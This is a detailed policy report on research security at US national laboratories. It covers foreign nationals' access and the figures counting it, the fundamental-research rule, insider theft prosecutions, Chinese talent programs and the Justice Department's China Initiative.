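# Research security at US national laboratories: foreign access, insider theft and policy responses

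## The laboratories, their foreign researchers and the rule that basic research stays open

Research security is the protection of research from theft, and from transfers abroad that harm the country paying for it. Much of the US debate about it concerns the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. They design the country's nuclear weapons and run its most powerful supercomputers for open science. Thousands of their staff, visitors and outside users are citizens of other countries, including China and Russia. Some members of Congress want to bar nearly all Chinese and Russian citizens from the laboratories. The department has tightened its rules but says the laboratories need foreign scientists.

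### What the laboratories do

The national laboratory system grew out of the wartime Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, but weapons are now only part of its work. At the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' hearing *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk* (2025), Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico listed artificial intelligence, vaccine development and astrophysics among the Department of Energy's fields. He also called the department the largest federal supporter of research in the physical sciences.

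Contractors, including universities, run most of the laboratories, so a typical laboratory scientist works for a contractor and is not a civil servant. The Department of Energy's security rules apply to these scientists through the contracts. Berkeley Lab (2026), in California, tells foreign researchers that as a federal contractor it must follow the department's requirements on employment and access.

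The three national security laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design nuclear weapons. They belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that manages the nuclear stockpile. The department's intelligence director told a House subcommittee that their work is often classified and requires the highest levels of security (*Testimony of Jay Tilden*, 2025). The department's Office of Science directly oversees another ten laboratories, according to the Association of American Universities (AAU). These concentrate on fundamental science, from high-energy physics to high-performance computing, and receive thousands of researchers from around the world. Other offices of the department oversee the remaining four laboratories.

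Some laboratories do both weapons work and open science. Tilden described laboratories where classified projects, unclassified projects on sensitive technologies and fundamental research go on side by side. Lawrence Livermore, for example, is a partner in the Joint Genome Institute, which sequences the DNA of plants and microbes for scientists worldwide.

The Joint Genome Institute is a user facility, meaning a large shared instrument or service that outside researchers can apply to use. The DOE Office of Science requires such a facility to be open to applicants "without regard to nationality or institutional affiliation". Reviewers allocate time based on proposals' scientific merit. Users who intend to publish their results pay nothing, while those who want to keep them private pay the full cost. The office has 27 of these facilities, which serve nearly 39,000 users a year, according to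 its *FY 2026 Office of Science Budget in Brief*.

Federal law is slightly more restrictive than the office's definition. The U.S. Code's *Supporting research and technical analysis* requires the department to accommodate foreign users whose countries do the same for Americans, and gives the Secretary of Energy discretion over the rest. Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas argued at the 2025 hearing that China and Russia do not reciprocate, though none of the three witnesses could say how many American scientists were at comparable Chinese or Russian sites.

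Many users never visit a laboratory. Everyone who uses the supercomputers at Argonne, Oak Ridge and Berkeley logs in remotely, according to DOE Office of Science's *User Statistics Collection Practices, FY 2026* (2025). Remote use is also the norm at the Environmental Molecular Sciences Laboratory (EMSL), a collection of microscopes, spectrometers and computers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State. EMSL had 599 users in fiscal 2025, which ended on September 30, 2025. Its *User and Proposal Statistics* (2026) lists 504 users as remote and 76 as on site. A remote user there might operate an instrument over the network or only arrange with the staff to send in a sample.

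### Secret, controlled and open research

Classified information is information that officials have formally marked as secret because its release would damage national security. Access requires a security clearance, which the government ordinarily grants only to US citizens, so the dispute over foreign researchers is mostly about unclassified work.

The law limits who may receive some unclassified information, which the government calls controlled unclassified information. Examples are certain details about nuclear facilities and materials, weak points in the energy grid and flaws in computer systems. The Department of Energy groups this information with export-controlled technology, and with research areas on an internal restricted list, the Science and Technology Risk Matrix, under the name "sensitive subjects". The term comes from the department's *Unclassified Foreign National Access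 Program* (2026), the order that governs foreign access to the laboratories.

Fundamental research is basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. It excludes proprietary research and industrial development, whose results companies or governments ordinarily withhold. Much of the laboratories' unclassified work is fundamental research, according to the Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program Frequently Asked Questions*.

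The definition dates from September 1985, when President Ronald Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Officials and scientists had by then argued for almost a decade over whether to restrict unclassified science that might help the Soviet Union. In 1982 the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study of the question, led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. Corson's panel found that a significant amount of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little to the loss. The directive, published as the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), repeats that finding and warns that the problem could grow as universities, government and industry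 work more closely together.

Under the rule, an agency must decide before funding a project whether the results need to be classified. If they do, the standard secrecy procedures apply. If they do not, the agency may not restrict how the researchers conduct or report the work, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". Agencies must also periodically review their grants and contracts to see whether any now call for classification. An agency that is worried about a piece of fundamental research can therefore classify it or leave it unrestricted, but cannot invent a lesser restriction of its own.

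Scientists had fought for this policy, and the *Physics Today* editorial *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* (1985) called it a milestone. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole. The exception for statutes, at least, is wide. Export controls rest on statute, and in December 2024 Congress passed a statute barring citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the national security laboratories unless they receive a waiver.

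NSDD-189 protects research and its results but gives nobody a right to enter a laboratory. The department makes the same distinction in its access order. A foreign researcher can receive unclassified results without a review if they have been cleared for publication and do not involve a sensitive subject, but usually needs a review to enter the building where the work was done.

The Department of Energy's 2026 order still lists NSDD-189 among its references, but it also restricts some unclassified research areas for nationals of certain countries. That is hard to reconcile with the directive, which protects the conduct of unclassified fundamental research as well as its publication. The department gets around this in its answers to frequently asked questions, which treat information under a risk-matrix restriction as outside the exemption for openly shared research. Whether this respects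 the directive depends on whether an agency can take a subject out of fundamental research by putting it on a list.

### Who is a foreign national

The Department of Energy defines a foreign national as anyone without US citizenship or nationality, including stateless people. Permanent residents (green card holders) count as foreign nationals until they naturalize, but people with both US and another citizenship do not. The department says its treatment of green card holders balances open science with security by letting them take part after an extra layer of review.

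The department counts a foreign national as a national of a country of risk, a category that includes China and Russia, if they were born there, hold its citizenship, or work for or represent an organization based there. A Canadian citizen born in Shanghai therefore goes through the same review as a Chinese citizen, as does a French physicist working on behalf of a Chinese university. An American citizen born in Shanghai does not, because the rule covers only foreign nationals.

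"Access" is just as broad, including both entering a site and using the department's information or technology remotely. Access of any length requires a request, whether for a two-hour on-site job interview or a two-year research post.

### What the access figures measure

The most quoted figure comes from the Senate Intelligence Committee, which reported in 2024 that about 40,000 foreign citizens received access in fiscal 2023, more than 8,000 of them from China and Russia. FYI's *US Lawmakers Aim to Limit Citizens of China and Russia from Accessing DOE Labs*, from the American Institute of Physics, presumed that many of these were visits to user facilities. The committee's wording, as quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026), covers more than visits, because it refers to people with permission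 to access "the premises, information, or technology" of the laboratories. The department's tracking database also has a "No Show" category for people who obtained approval and never came. When Cotton told the 2025 hearing that one in five foreign scientists in the laboratories is Chinese or Russian, the ratio matched the committee's figures, but those figures do not show how many of these people ever entered a laboratory.

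In a June 2025 letter, Senator Joni Ernst of Iowa asked the department how many visitors had come from Russia, China and Iran in fiscal 2022, 2023 and 2024 (Office of Sen. Joni Ernst, 2025). The totals that followed, reported in RealClearInvestigations' *US Adversaries Visited Sensitive Labs Under Biden* (2026), were 28,028 Chinese nationals, or about 9,300 a year, 1,608 Russians and 304 Iranians for September 1, 2021 to August 31, 2024. The Washington Free Beacon describes these totals as "nearly 30,000 trips" in one sentence and as numbers of people in the next. The difference matters because a physicist who came each summer of that period would count as one person but three trips.

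The letter *Cotton, Senators to Wright* (Office of Sen. Tom Cotton, January 2026) put the number of Chinese nationals approved for access in fiscal 2024 at about 3,200, excluding green card holders. This is almost certainly a narrower count than the 8,000 for fiscal 2023, so the difference doesn't show that access collapsed. If both figures were annual totals on the same basis as the 28,028, fiscal 2022 would have to account for nearly 17,000 Chinese nationals, which is hard to believe. The exclusion of green card holders explains some of the gap, and the 3,200 may also leave out laboratory employees or users of the shared facilities.

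The most detailed breakdown is for fiscal 2025. In a June 2026 letter, Cotton and Senator Mike Lee of Utah used the department's data to separate Chinese nationals' access by type (Office of Sen. Mike Lee, 2026).

| Period | Figure | What it covers | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 | About 40,000, including over 8,000 from China and Russia | Foreign citizens with permission to access sites, information or technology | Senate Intelligence Committee, quoted by the Washington Free Beacon |
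| September 2021 to August 2024 | 28,028 | Accesses by Chinese nationals over three years; people or trips unclear | RealClearInvestigations, from Ernst's office |
| Fiscal 2024 | About 3,200 | Chinese nationals approved for access, without green card holders | Office of Sen. Tom Cotton |
| Fiscal 2025 | About 1,900 | Short-term visits by Chinese nationals | Office of Sen. Mike Lee |
| Fiscal 2025 | About 1,300 | Long-term research assignments | Office of Sen. Mike Lee |
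| Fiscal 2025 | About 2,100 | Chinese nationals employed at the laboratories | Office of Sen. Mike Lee |
| Fiscal 2025 | Over 5,000 | Uses of user facilities, on site and remote | Office of Sen. Mike Lee |

The sum of the four fiscal 2025 figures for Chinese nationals in the laboratories, more than 10,000, has no clear meaning because visits are events, employees are people, and the user figure might be either. The Office of Science's rule, set out in Dehmer's *Defining and Counting Users for the Office of Science User Facilities* (2013), is to count each person once per facility per year, however often that person uses it. Someone who uses three facilities can count three times, and the facilities are not required to compare their lists. If the senators' figure of 5,000 users follows this rule, it does not count separate sessions, but it may count some people more than once. If it does count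 sessions, a much smaller group could have produced it.

The same people also appear under several headings. Of EMSL's 599 users in fiscal 2025, 225 came from Pacific Northwest or another of the department's laboratories, so they were probably already laboratory employees. A Chinese chemist who works at Berkeley, runs calculations on the supercomputer there, sends samples to EMSL and gives a talk at Argonne could be counted as one employee, two facility users and one visitor. The figure of 2,100 employees is the most reliable of the four, and it sets a minimum for the number of Chinese nationals with access that year. The senators did not give a total that counted each person only once.

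The department's public data do not fill the gap. The department records access requests in a database that only US citizens may open, and counts by nationality have come out mainly through senators who asked for them. The user data published in the DOE Office of Science's *By Institution* are sorted by where users work. EMSL's statistics appear to be sorted the same way, with 44 "foreign" users listed alongside separate groups for universities, industry and the department's laboratories. A Chinese doctoral student at an American university would presumably be counted in the university group.

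The totals also do not distinguish a remote login for published astrophysics from work on a technology under export control. Cotton and Lee did not have that information, and in their June 2026 letter they asked whether Chinese nationals at the laboratories have access to controlled technologies and, if so, how many.

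## How research is taken or transferred, with the documented laboratory cases

Research leaves a laboratory by several routes, most of them usually legal. Few people have been prosecuted for taking research from the national laboratories. In the best-known cases, prosecutors won convictions of US citizens for mishandling information or lying, but never proved that a foreign government had received secret research. Far more scientists have legally taken their skills to China, and some went on to do weapons research there.

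### The routes

The most obvious route is for an insider, meaning anyone with authorized access, to copy or carry away files, software, samples or a computer. This is the route most likely to be a crime, but which crime depends on the material. Taking a government laptop abroad without permission can count as theft of government property. Sending controlled reactor software to another country without authorization breaks export rules. Passing on "Restricted Data", the legal term for classified information about nuclear weapons and nuclear material, violates the Atomic Energy Act.

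Remote access lets researchers abroad obtain data without traveling to the United States. A researcher who runs a simulation on a laboratory supercomputer gets the results, some expensive machine time and practice with the code. This is legal for an approved user on an approved project, and results meant for publication will become public anyway. It becomes illegal if the user exceeds the laboratory's authorization or gains access to controlled technology without a required license. None of the prosecutions described below involved a remote user.

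A laboratory scientist can also hold a second, paid post abroad. The foreign employer gets the scientist's time and advice, and perhaps ideas that American taxpayers funded. Paul Dabbar, the Department of Energy's under secretary for science in the first Trump administration, told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources in 2025 that when he arrived, department policy let laboratory researchers work for China at the same time. Holding such a post was therefore not itself an offense, though lying about it to a federal investigator was.

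Joint projects and publications transfer ideas and methods, usually because the scientists want them to. For fundamental research, this sharing is legal and is the purpose of the work. Anna Puglisi, a former US national counterintelligence officer for East Asia, argued at the same hearing that a dishonest partner wants more than the published paper. She said such partners often steal the data, practical know-how and records of what failed, which take the most time and money to produce. Partners in allied countries can also be a weak point. Dabbar testified that Chinese visitors had tried to get accelerator technology invented at a US national laboratory from a laboratory in Germany, but did not name either laboratory.

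Finally, scientists go home, or move to a third country, with what they have learned. The law bars them from revealing classified or export-controlled information, but not from using their general training. Restrictions can even push people to leave. Senator Bill Cassidy of Louisiana told the hearing about a Chinese scientist in the United States who lost access to secret work early in the Cold War, returned to China and helped start its missile program. The description fits Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology who left for China in 1955.

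### How talent programs recruit

A foreign talent program is a government scheme to recruit scientists from abroad, often the country's own citizens who trained elsewhere. The fullest account of how such programs have worked at a national laboratory is *The Los Alamos Club* (2022), by Strider, a company that sells intelligence about such risks to businesses and other organizations. The report describes more than 470 Chinese programs, run by the central government, provinces, cities and individual institutions.

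China's best-known talent recruitment program, the Thousand Talents Program, began in 2008 under the Communist Party department that controls party appointments. Each recruit received 1 million yuan, about $155,000, and a research subsidy of 3 million to 5 million yuan. A branch for scientists under 40 started in 2011 and paid roughly half as much, or less. China folded the program into a broader plan for recruiting foreign experts in 2019.

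Not all recruits had to move to China. A 2001 Chinese government policy offered scholars who stayed overseas rewards for seven kinds of service, including part-time work in China, joint research with Chinese institutions, and using a foreign institute to train people for Chinese employers. According to Strider, program contracts typically require members abroad to host and train visiting researchers from China, often without the host institution's knowledge. Each recruit can therefore bring in others. Permanent staff at Los Alamos are well placed to do this because they review applications from postdoctoral researchers (scientists on temporary contracts after their doctorates).

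In 2017, a recruitment advertisement for a research position at a nanotechnology center appeared under the name of a permanent Los Alamos staff member. The Chinese version asked for students on a Chinese state scholarship that requires its holders to return to China, but the English version did not mention the scholarship. Strider found at least ten Los Alamos researchers who had come on that scholarship.

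Other approaches are direct offers of money. Geraldine Richmond, Dabbar's successor under President Biden, told the senators about a recent letter offering her $40,000 plus expenses for an hour's work in China. Heinrich said financial distress is probably the leading warning sign that someone is open to recruitment.

The Department of Energy barred its employees and contractors from foreign talent programs in 2019, and Congress later passed legislation on them. Before then, joining one was not in itself a crime, although some members broke the law by hiding their membership or taking protected information with them.

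### Wen Ho Lee and the Cox Report

The current dispute stems from an earlier one over China's nuclear weapons. In May 1999 a House select committee led by Representative Christopher Cox of California published a declassified version of its findings, known as the Cox Report. It concluded that China had stolen classified information on seven American thermonuclear warheads and that Chinese spies had penetrated the weapons laboratories for decades.

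US intelligence agencies had published a more guarded assessment a month earlier. They agreed that China had obtained weapons secrets by espionage and that these had probably sped up its program. They did not know whether China had any blueprints or other design documents. They also credited China's progress to other sources, several of them legal: conferences, publications, contacts with foreign scientists, press leaks and China's own research. They could not determine how much each had contributed.

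Investigators looking for the source of the loss suspected Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist born in Taiwan who had become a US citizen. They found that he had copied files used to simulate nuclear weapons onto portable tapes, and in December 1999 a grand jury indicted him on 59 counts. Prosecutors never charged him with giving warhead designs to China. Lee spent nine months in solitary confinement awaiting trial. In September 2000 prosecutors dropped all but one count, Lee pleaded guilty to unlawfully retaining national defense information, and the judge apologized to him and released him for time served. The FBI never recovered several of the tapes, which Lee said he had thrown away. Prosecutors did not show that any foreign state had received their contents.

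### Prosecutions since Lee

Pedro Mascheroni passed nuclear secrets to an undercover FBI agent. Mascheroni, a physicist and naturalized US citizen from Argentina, had worked at Los Alamos from 1979 until the laboratory laid him off in 1988. According to New Hampshire Public Radio (2015), he told agents posing as Venezuelan officials that he could design 40 nuclear weapons for Venezuela and supervise their construction. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Workers at Los Alamos National Laboratory Plead Guilty*, he admitted that he had communicated Restricted Data in November 2008 and July 2009, some 20 years after leaving the laboratory, and had kept classified information at home.

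Mascheroni's wife, Marjorie Roxby Mascheroni, admitted conspiring with him. She was a US citizen who had worked as a technical writer and editor at Los Alamos until 2010. The judge sentenced Mascheroni to five years in prison and his wife to a year and a day, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Sentencing Memorandum as to P.L. Mascheroni, January 12, 2015* (2015). Prosecutors did not allege that Venezuela had asked for or received anything.

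Jianyu Huang, a naturalized US citizen from China, worked at Sandia in a nanotechnology user facility that did unclassified, open science, and his case did not involve secrets. Before a Sandia-approved trip to a conference in China in 2011, he told a counterintelligence officer that he would not take any government electronics. But he took his government laptop, and customs officers seized it from his baggage when he came back about two and a half weeks later.

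Prosecutors also accused Huang of using laboratory equipment for three years to do research for Chinese businesses and universities. That would have been a much more serious transfer, but he pleaded guilty only to the false statement and the unlawful transport of the laptop, according to *Former Sandia Corporation Scientist Sentenced for Taking Government Property to China*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Mexico. He received a year and a day in prison. The plea established that the laptop had been in China, but not that anyone there had copied its contents.

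Turab Lookman, a physicist at Los Alamos, pleaded guilty to lying about his dealings with the Thousand Talents Program. In June 2018 a counterintelligence investigator at the laboratory asked him whether he had applied to the program or been approached by it, and he said no. He later admitted that it had recruited him and accepted him for pay, according to *Former scientist from Los Alamos National Laboratory pleads guilty in federal court* (2020), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Mexico. Exchange Monitor reported that prosecutors had charged him with making three false statements, the first on an electronic form in 2017, and agreed to drop two of the charges.

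Lookman received five years' probation and a $75,000 fine (Department of Justice, *Former Employee At Los Alamos National Laboratory Sentenced To Probation*, 2020). The Department of Justice counted the case as part of its China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage. Lookman was born in India, studied in Britain and lived in Canada before becoming a US citizen, according to Physics World's *US energy department cracks down on foreign recruitment programmes*.

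Prosecutors called Lookman a serious threat because his security clearance gave him access to closely guarded nuclear secrets. His lawyer said they had exaggerated that access. *Legal Docket by CourtListener*, a page by APA Justice, a group that advocates for Asian American scientists, draws on local newspapers and reports no evidence that Lookman had unlawfully obtained nuclear secrets or planned to share them. His contact with China came partly through the laboratory's joint research with Chinese scientists, which the Department of Energy later ended.

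Prosecutors did not prove in any of these cases that research had reached a foreign state. A conviction for lying or for taking a laptop does not require that proof, so the outcomes neither confirm nor rule out a loss.

### The Idaho case and the latest record

The clearest public example of someone trying to take controlled technology out of the country is from Idaho National Laboratory, the Department of Energy's main nuclear energy laboratory. According to the department's Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2024), a contractor's employee, possibly an ordinary member of the laboratory's staff, tried to board a flight to South Korea with reactor design software that the laboratory owned. The software was unclassified but fell under Part 810, a regulation that controls the sharing of civilian nuclear technology with other countries.

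Investigators searched the employee's work emails and chats and found that the employee knew about the export restrictions and had been in contact with a foreign government, which the inspector general did not name. The laboratory fired the employee. The FBI and Homeland Security Investigations, the investigative arm of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, were still working on the case in early 2024. The inspector general did not state the employee's citizenship, report any criminal charge, or say that a foreign government had received the software.

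The incident attracted more attention a year later, when The Korea Times (2025) reported it as South Koreans were asking why the department had put their country in the lowest category of its Sensitive Countries List. Nationals of listed countries get extra review. South Korea is a US ally with a large nuclear industry, so the case shows that commercially valuable research can attract friendly countries as well as rivals.

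The most recent investigation results include little that is comparable. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) lists 22 investigations with outcomes between October 2025 and March 2026. One led to a guilty plea and sentences under the Arms Export Control Act, which governs exports of military technology, though the case's title does not mention a laboratory. Three concerned theft of government property. Most of the others were fraud cases, including some over false timecards and pandemic loans. However, the FBI leads espionage investigations, so the list might not include a spying case that the FBI handled alone.

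Dabbar told the senators of far worse losses. He said Chinese nationals employed at the laboratories had stolen inventions and taken them to China to commercialize, and that officials had found people at one laboratory doing joint nuclear weapons work with China. He did not name the people or the laboratories in his oral testimony. Some of the evidence may be classified, and Heinrich complained that senators could not properly answer parts of the witnesses' written testimony in an open hearing. Until more of the evidence is public, outsiders cannot tell whether these were crimes, breaches of policy or collaborations that the department had once allowed.

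### The Los Alamos scientists who went to China

Strider's study covers the movement of people rather than theft. It identified at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and returned to China between 1987 and 2021, fewer than five a year on average. Of these, 98 had been postdoctoral researchers, 49 visiting scholars and 15 permanent staff. The first two groups, who held temporary posts, made up more than 90 percent of the total.

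Of the 113 postdoctoral researchers and permanent staff, at least 90 joined Chinese government talent programs, including 13 of the 15 permanent staff. Fifty-nine of the 90 joined the Thousand Talents Program or its youth branch. This is strong evidence that the programs were an important part of how China brought these scientists back, but it does not show how many would have returned without the money or how many turned it down.

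Strider worked from public sources, mostly Chinese university profiles, official documents and news reports. It did not publish how it searched for people or decided whom to include. Its figures are minimums, and they probably miss more people in the later years, because information about the Thousand Talents Program began to disappear from Chinese websites in October 2018. Strider's account also has small inconsistencies, such as giving both 2010 and 2012 as the year one prominent scientist left Los Alamos.

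The more important missing figure is the number of Chinese scientists who worked at Los Alamos and stayed in the United States. Without it, the 162 who returned to China could be most of the total or a small fraction. Richmond said at the Senate hearing that 88 percent of Chinese citizens who graduate in the United States are still there after five years, and 81 percent after ten. Those figures are only a rough guide because they cover graduates in general, and visiting scholars on leave from a Chinese institute are presumably much more likely to go home.

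Some of the returning scientists have helped the Chinese military. Chen Shiyi, an expert on turbulence, spent the 1990s at Los Alamos and later taught at Johns Hopkins University. He returned to China in 2005 and later directed a Peking University laboratory that contributed to China's hypersonic glide vehicle, a maneuverable weapon that flies at more than five times the speed of sound. He then became president of a university in Shenzhen. By 2022, that university employed at least 15 former Los Alamos scientists. Among former Los Alamos scientists outside that university, Strider counted at least 13 who worked for Chinese defense organizations or on research those organizations sponsored, and at least seven with ties to China's main nuclear weapons institute.

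Los Alamos's contribution is harder to determine. He Guowei, whose team in Beijing models the turbulence that submarines generate, worked at a French research center before Los Alamos and at a NASA center afterward. He could have learned the same methods at any of the three institutions or from published research.

Zhao Yusheng, who held a high-level security clearance, led a US government project at Los Alamos in 2004 and 2005 on hard materials for warheads that penetrate deep underground. A postdoctoral researcher whom Zhao had sponsored returned to China and in 2007 filed a defense patent on similar technology. Strider judges that the researcher probably used or reproduced Los Alamos research. But Zhao had discussed the materials' military promise in a Los Alamos journal in 2004, and Strider does not show whether the patent depended on nonpublic information.

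Perhaps the most troubling case is a former permanent researcher at Los Alamos, whom Strider does not name. After leaving the laboratory, the researcher was a professor at an American university and a Thousand Talents recruit at a Chinese university with close military ties. Between 2009 and 2015, the US Army and Air Force provided about $1.8 million for the professor's work on advanced materials. While doing that work, the professor also led a Chinese military project worth 390 million yuan, about $60 million at Strider's exchange rate. Whether this was illegal would depend on what the professor had told the university and the funders, which Strider does not report.

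Strider says it is not suggesting that anyone it names broke the law, and it does not accuse Los Alamos of complicity. On the evidence it presents, nearly everything it describes was lawful. Scientists finished temporary contracts or resigned, then took jobs in another country. The department did not ban participation in talent programs until 2019, near the end of the period, and the ban applied to current employees and contractors.

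Strider's marketing has a different tone. *Los Alamos to the PRC* calls the same scientists a "hidden network" and their hiring "covert recruitment", then offers to explain how organizations can protect themselves. The web page for *The Los Alamos Club* (2023) has a button for requesting a product demonstration. Strider earns money when laboratories and companies worry about this problem. That doesn't make its figures wrong, but it is a reason to want the method published.

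Politicians have also left out the disclaimer. In a letter to the Department of Energy and the White House science office, the Office of Rep. Waltz (2022) cited the 162 scientists in arguing that China acquires technology illicitly. At the 2025 hearing, Lee spoke of China "siphoning off American research" and gave examples of weapons that match those in the study.

### Which safeguards could reach which routes

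Each of the main safeguards covers some of these routes and leaves others open.

| Safeguard | Routes it could reach | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Visa screening | Visits and training by people not yet in the country | Remote users, citizens and people already admitted |
| Laboratory access reviews and nationality bans | On-site and remote work by foreign nationals | US citizens, and anything already published |
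| Export controls | Controlled files, equipment and technical advice | Fundamental research and general skills |
| Monitoring of insiders | Copying, removal of equipment and misuse of accounts | Knowledge in people's heads, and former staff |
| Disclosure rules and talent program bans | Hidden posts abroad and recruitment of current staff | People who resign before taking the foreign job |
| Bans on research partners | Joint projects with listed organizations | Unlisted partners and scientists who move |

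Nationality rules would not have stopped any of the five people convicted in the cases above, because all were US citizens, four of them naturalized. Huang and Lookman were convicted of making false statements in counterintelligence interviews, and much of the evidence in the Idaho case came from a search of work messages. Convictions give a skewed picture, though, because a foreign national who takes files back to their own country is usually out of reach of US courts.

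A ban on Chinese nationals would have kept out many of the people in Strider's study, but Los Alamos would also have lost the research they did there. The other safeguards would have done little to stop them, because most left openly and took general skills with them. The United States can keep those skills only by persuading the scientists to stay. Strider recommends that the United States and its allies compete with China to attract and retain leading researchers.

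## How common theft is, judged by prosecutions and investigations

Nobody has measured how often people steal research from the national laboratories, because undetected thefts can't be counted. Estimates must rely on cases that authorities have found and made public, which are few compared with the number of foreign researchers at the laboratories. Many of the best-known prosecutions of academics involved undisclosed jobs and grants, and included no charge of theft.

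### The China Initiative

The largest group of relevant prosecutions comes from the China Initiative, which the Department of Justice launched in November 2018 and ended in February 2022. Its stated goal was to prosecute trade secret theft, hacking and economic espionage, and to protect critical infrastructure from risky foreign investments and compromised suppliers. It also aimed to counter covert Chinese influence in the United States. The plan called for prosecutors to develop a strategy for "non-traditional collectors", people such as laboratory researchers who are not professional spies but pass technology to another country.

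The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created the two central crimes. Economic espionage means stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government, or an organization or agent it controls. Theft of trade secrets is the commercial version, which requires no link to a foreign state. A trade secret must be valuable because it is secret, and its owner must have taken reasonable steps to protect it, so published research does not qualify.

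The department never explained how it decided which cases belonged to the program and never published data on them, as Chu and Hirono (2025) complained in a letter to congressional appropriators. Representative Judy Chu of California and Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii are Democrats who opposed the program.

For *The US Crackdown on Chinese Economic Espionage Is a Mess* (2021), Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao of MIT Technology Review built a database of 77 cases from the Justice Department's China Initiative, with more than 150 defendants. Nineteen cases (25 percent) included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Another 23 (30 percent) were mainly about "research integrity". In these, prosecutors typically accused academics of false statements or grant fraud for hiding foreign ties. The remaining cases included unlawful exports and money laundering. None of the 2018 cases concerned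 research integrity, but 16 of the 31 new cases in 2020 did.

By December 2021, courts had convicted about a quarter of the defendants. Many of the cases were still open, and some of the defendants were in China, where American courts could not reach them, so this rate can't fairly be compared with that of federal defendants in general, the great majority of whom plead guilty.

The legal news service Law360 counted 24 academics and government scientists charged under the program, according to APA Justice's *Watch Out for Unexplained Changes in the DOJ Online Report*. Nine of them had won an acquittal or dismissal by late 2021. The Justice Department then removed several of these failed cases from its online list without explanation, which made its record look better than it was.

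A dismissal does not establish innocence, however. In five of the dismissed cases, prosecutors had accused visiting researchers of hiding links to the Chinese military on their visa applications. The Justice Department dropped all five in July 2021, before a jury had weighed the evidence.

### How four academics' cases ended

Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was the most prominent defendant whose case collapsed. Federal agents arrested him in January 2021, and prosecutors accused him of hiding Chinese ties in a Department of Energy grant application. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that his laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. A year later, new information from the Department of Energy weakened the claim that Chen had to disclose those ties. Prosecutors dropped every charge because they could no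 longer meet their burden of proof (Dechert LLP, *Department of Justice “China Initiative” Dead in Name, Alive in Substance*, 2022).

Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, was tried on charges that he had defrauded NASA by concealing a part-time post at a university in Beijing. By law, NASA may not fund joint work with China. The FBI had first suspected Hu of spying and watched him for nearly two years, but he was never charged with it. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted him, finding no evidence that he had meant to deceive NASA. The University of Tennessee later gave him his job back.

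Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, was the only one of the four whose conviction stood. He had joined the Thousand Talents Program through a university in Wuhan that agreed to pay him up to $50,000 a month. In December 2021 a jury convicted him of lying to federal authorities about his Chinese ties, filing false tax returns and failing to report a Chinese bank account. The judge sentenced him in April 2023 to the two days he had already spent in jail, six months of home confinement and a $50,000 fine. In 2025 he took a post at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen.

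The case of Feng "Franklin" Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, took the longest. In 2019 he became the first academic charged under the program. Prosecutors said he had hidden a job at a Chinese university while he held grants from the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation. A jury convicted him in April 2022 of three counts of wire fraud and one false statement. The trial judge threw out the fraud convictions because Tao had done the research the agencies paid for and had not cheated them out of money. In July 2024 an appeals court voted two to one to reverse the remaining conviction. It held that his false statement, on a form for his university, could not have influenced any decision by the agencies.

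None of the four was charged with stealing research. Their cases are evidence of how honestly scientists fill in forms, and in two of them even that evidence was weak. Axios reported that Emily Weinstein, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued that treating cases like Lieber's as espionage "does more harm than good". She wanted the department to keep research integrity cases separate from espionage.

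### The end of the program and attempts to revive it

The Department of Justice came to a similar view. Matthew Olsen, head of its National Security Division, announced the end of the program in a speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022). He said that grouping cases under a label with China's name on it had created a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with Chinese ties. He also said that the grant fraud prosecutions were frightening scientists, and that threats from Russia, Iran and North Korea called for a broader strategy. Olsen did not concede bias, and said that genuine security concerns had driven the department's actions.

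The speech also announced that the National Security Division would supervise academic cases under new tests. It would assess the evidence that the researcher had meant to deceive, whether the omission mattered, and how the conduct affected national or economic security, then decide whether to prosecute or seek civil or administrative penalties instead. Researchers who voluntarily corrected their disclosures would have a good chance of avoiding charges. Prosecutors would probably have had difficulty meeting these tests in the cases against Chen, Hu and Tao.

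Republicans in the House of Representatives have repeatedly tried to bring the program back. In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a spending package and, in the accompanying report, told the department to restore the program. House lawmakers dropped that language before final passage in January 2026, according to *House drops effort to revive China Initiative* (Samson, 2026). Similar proposals had failed in the two previous fiscal years.

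A separate House bill, the *Protect America's Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act* (2026), would establish a six-year "CCP Initiative", named for the Chinese Communist Party. The bill again covers researchers in laboratories and universities as "nontraditional collectors". According to LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *Protect America’s Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act of 2025*, a House committee approved the bill by 14 votes to 9 in March 2026 and sent it to the full House in June.

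The bill would require the department to report each year on the initiative's effect on Chinese theft and the resulting economic losses. That would improve on the first program, which published no such data. However, the report would not have to include how many investigations ended without charges or how many prosecutions failed, so Congress could still have trouble telling whether the program was catching thieves.

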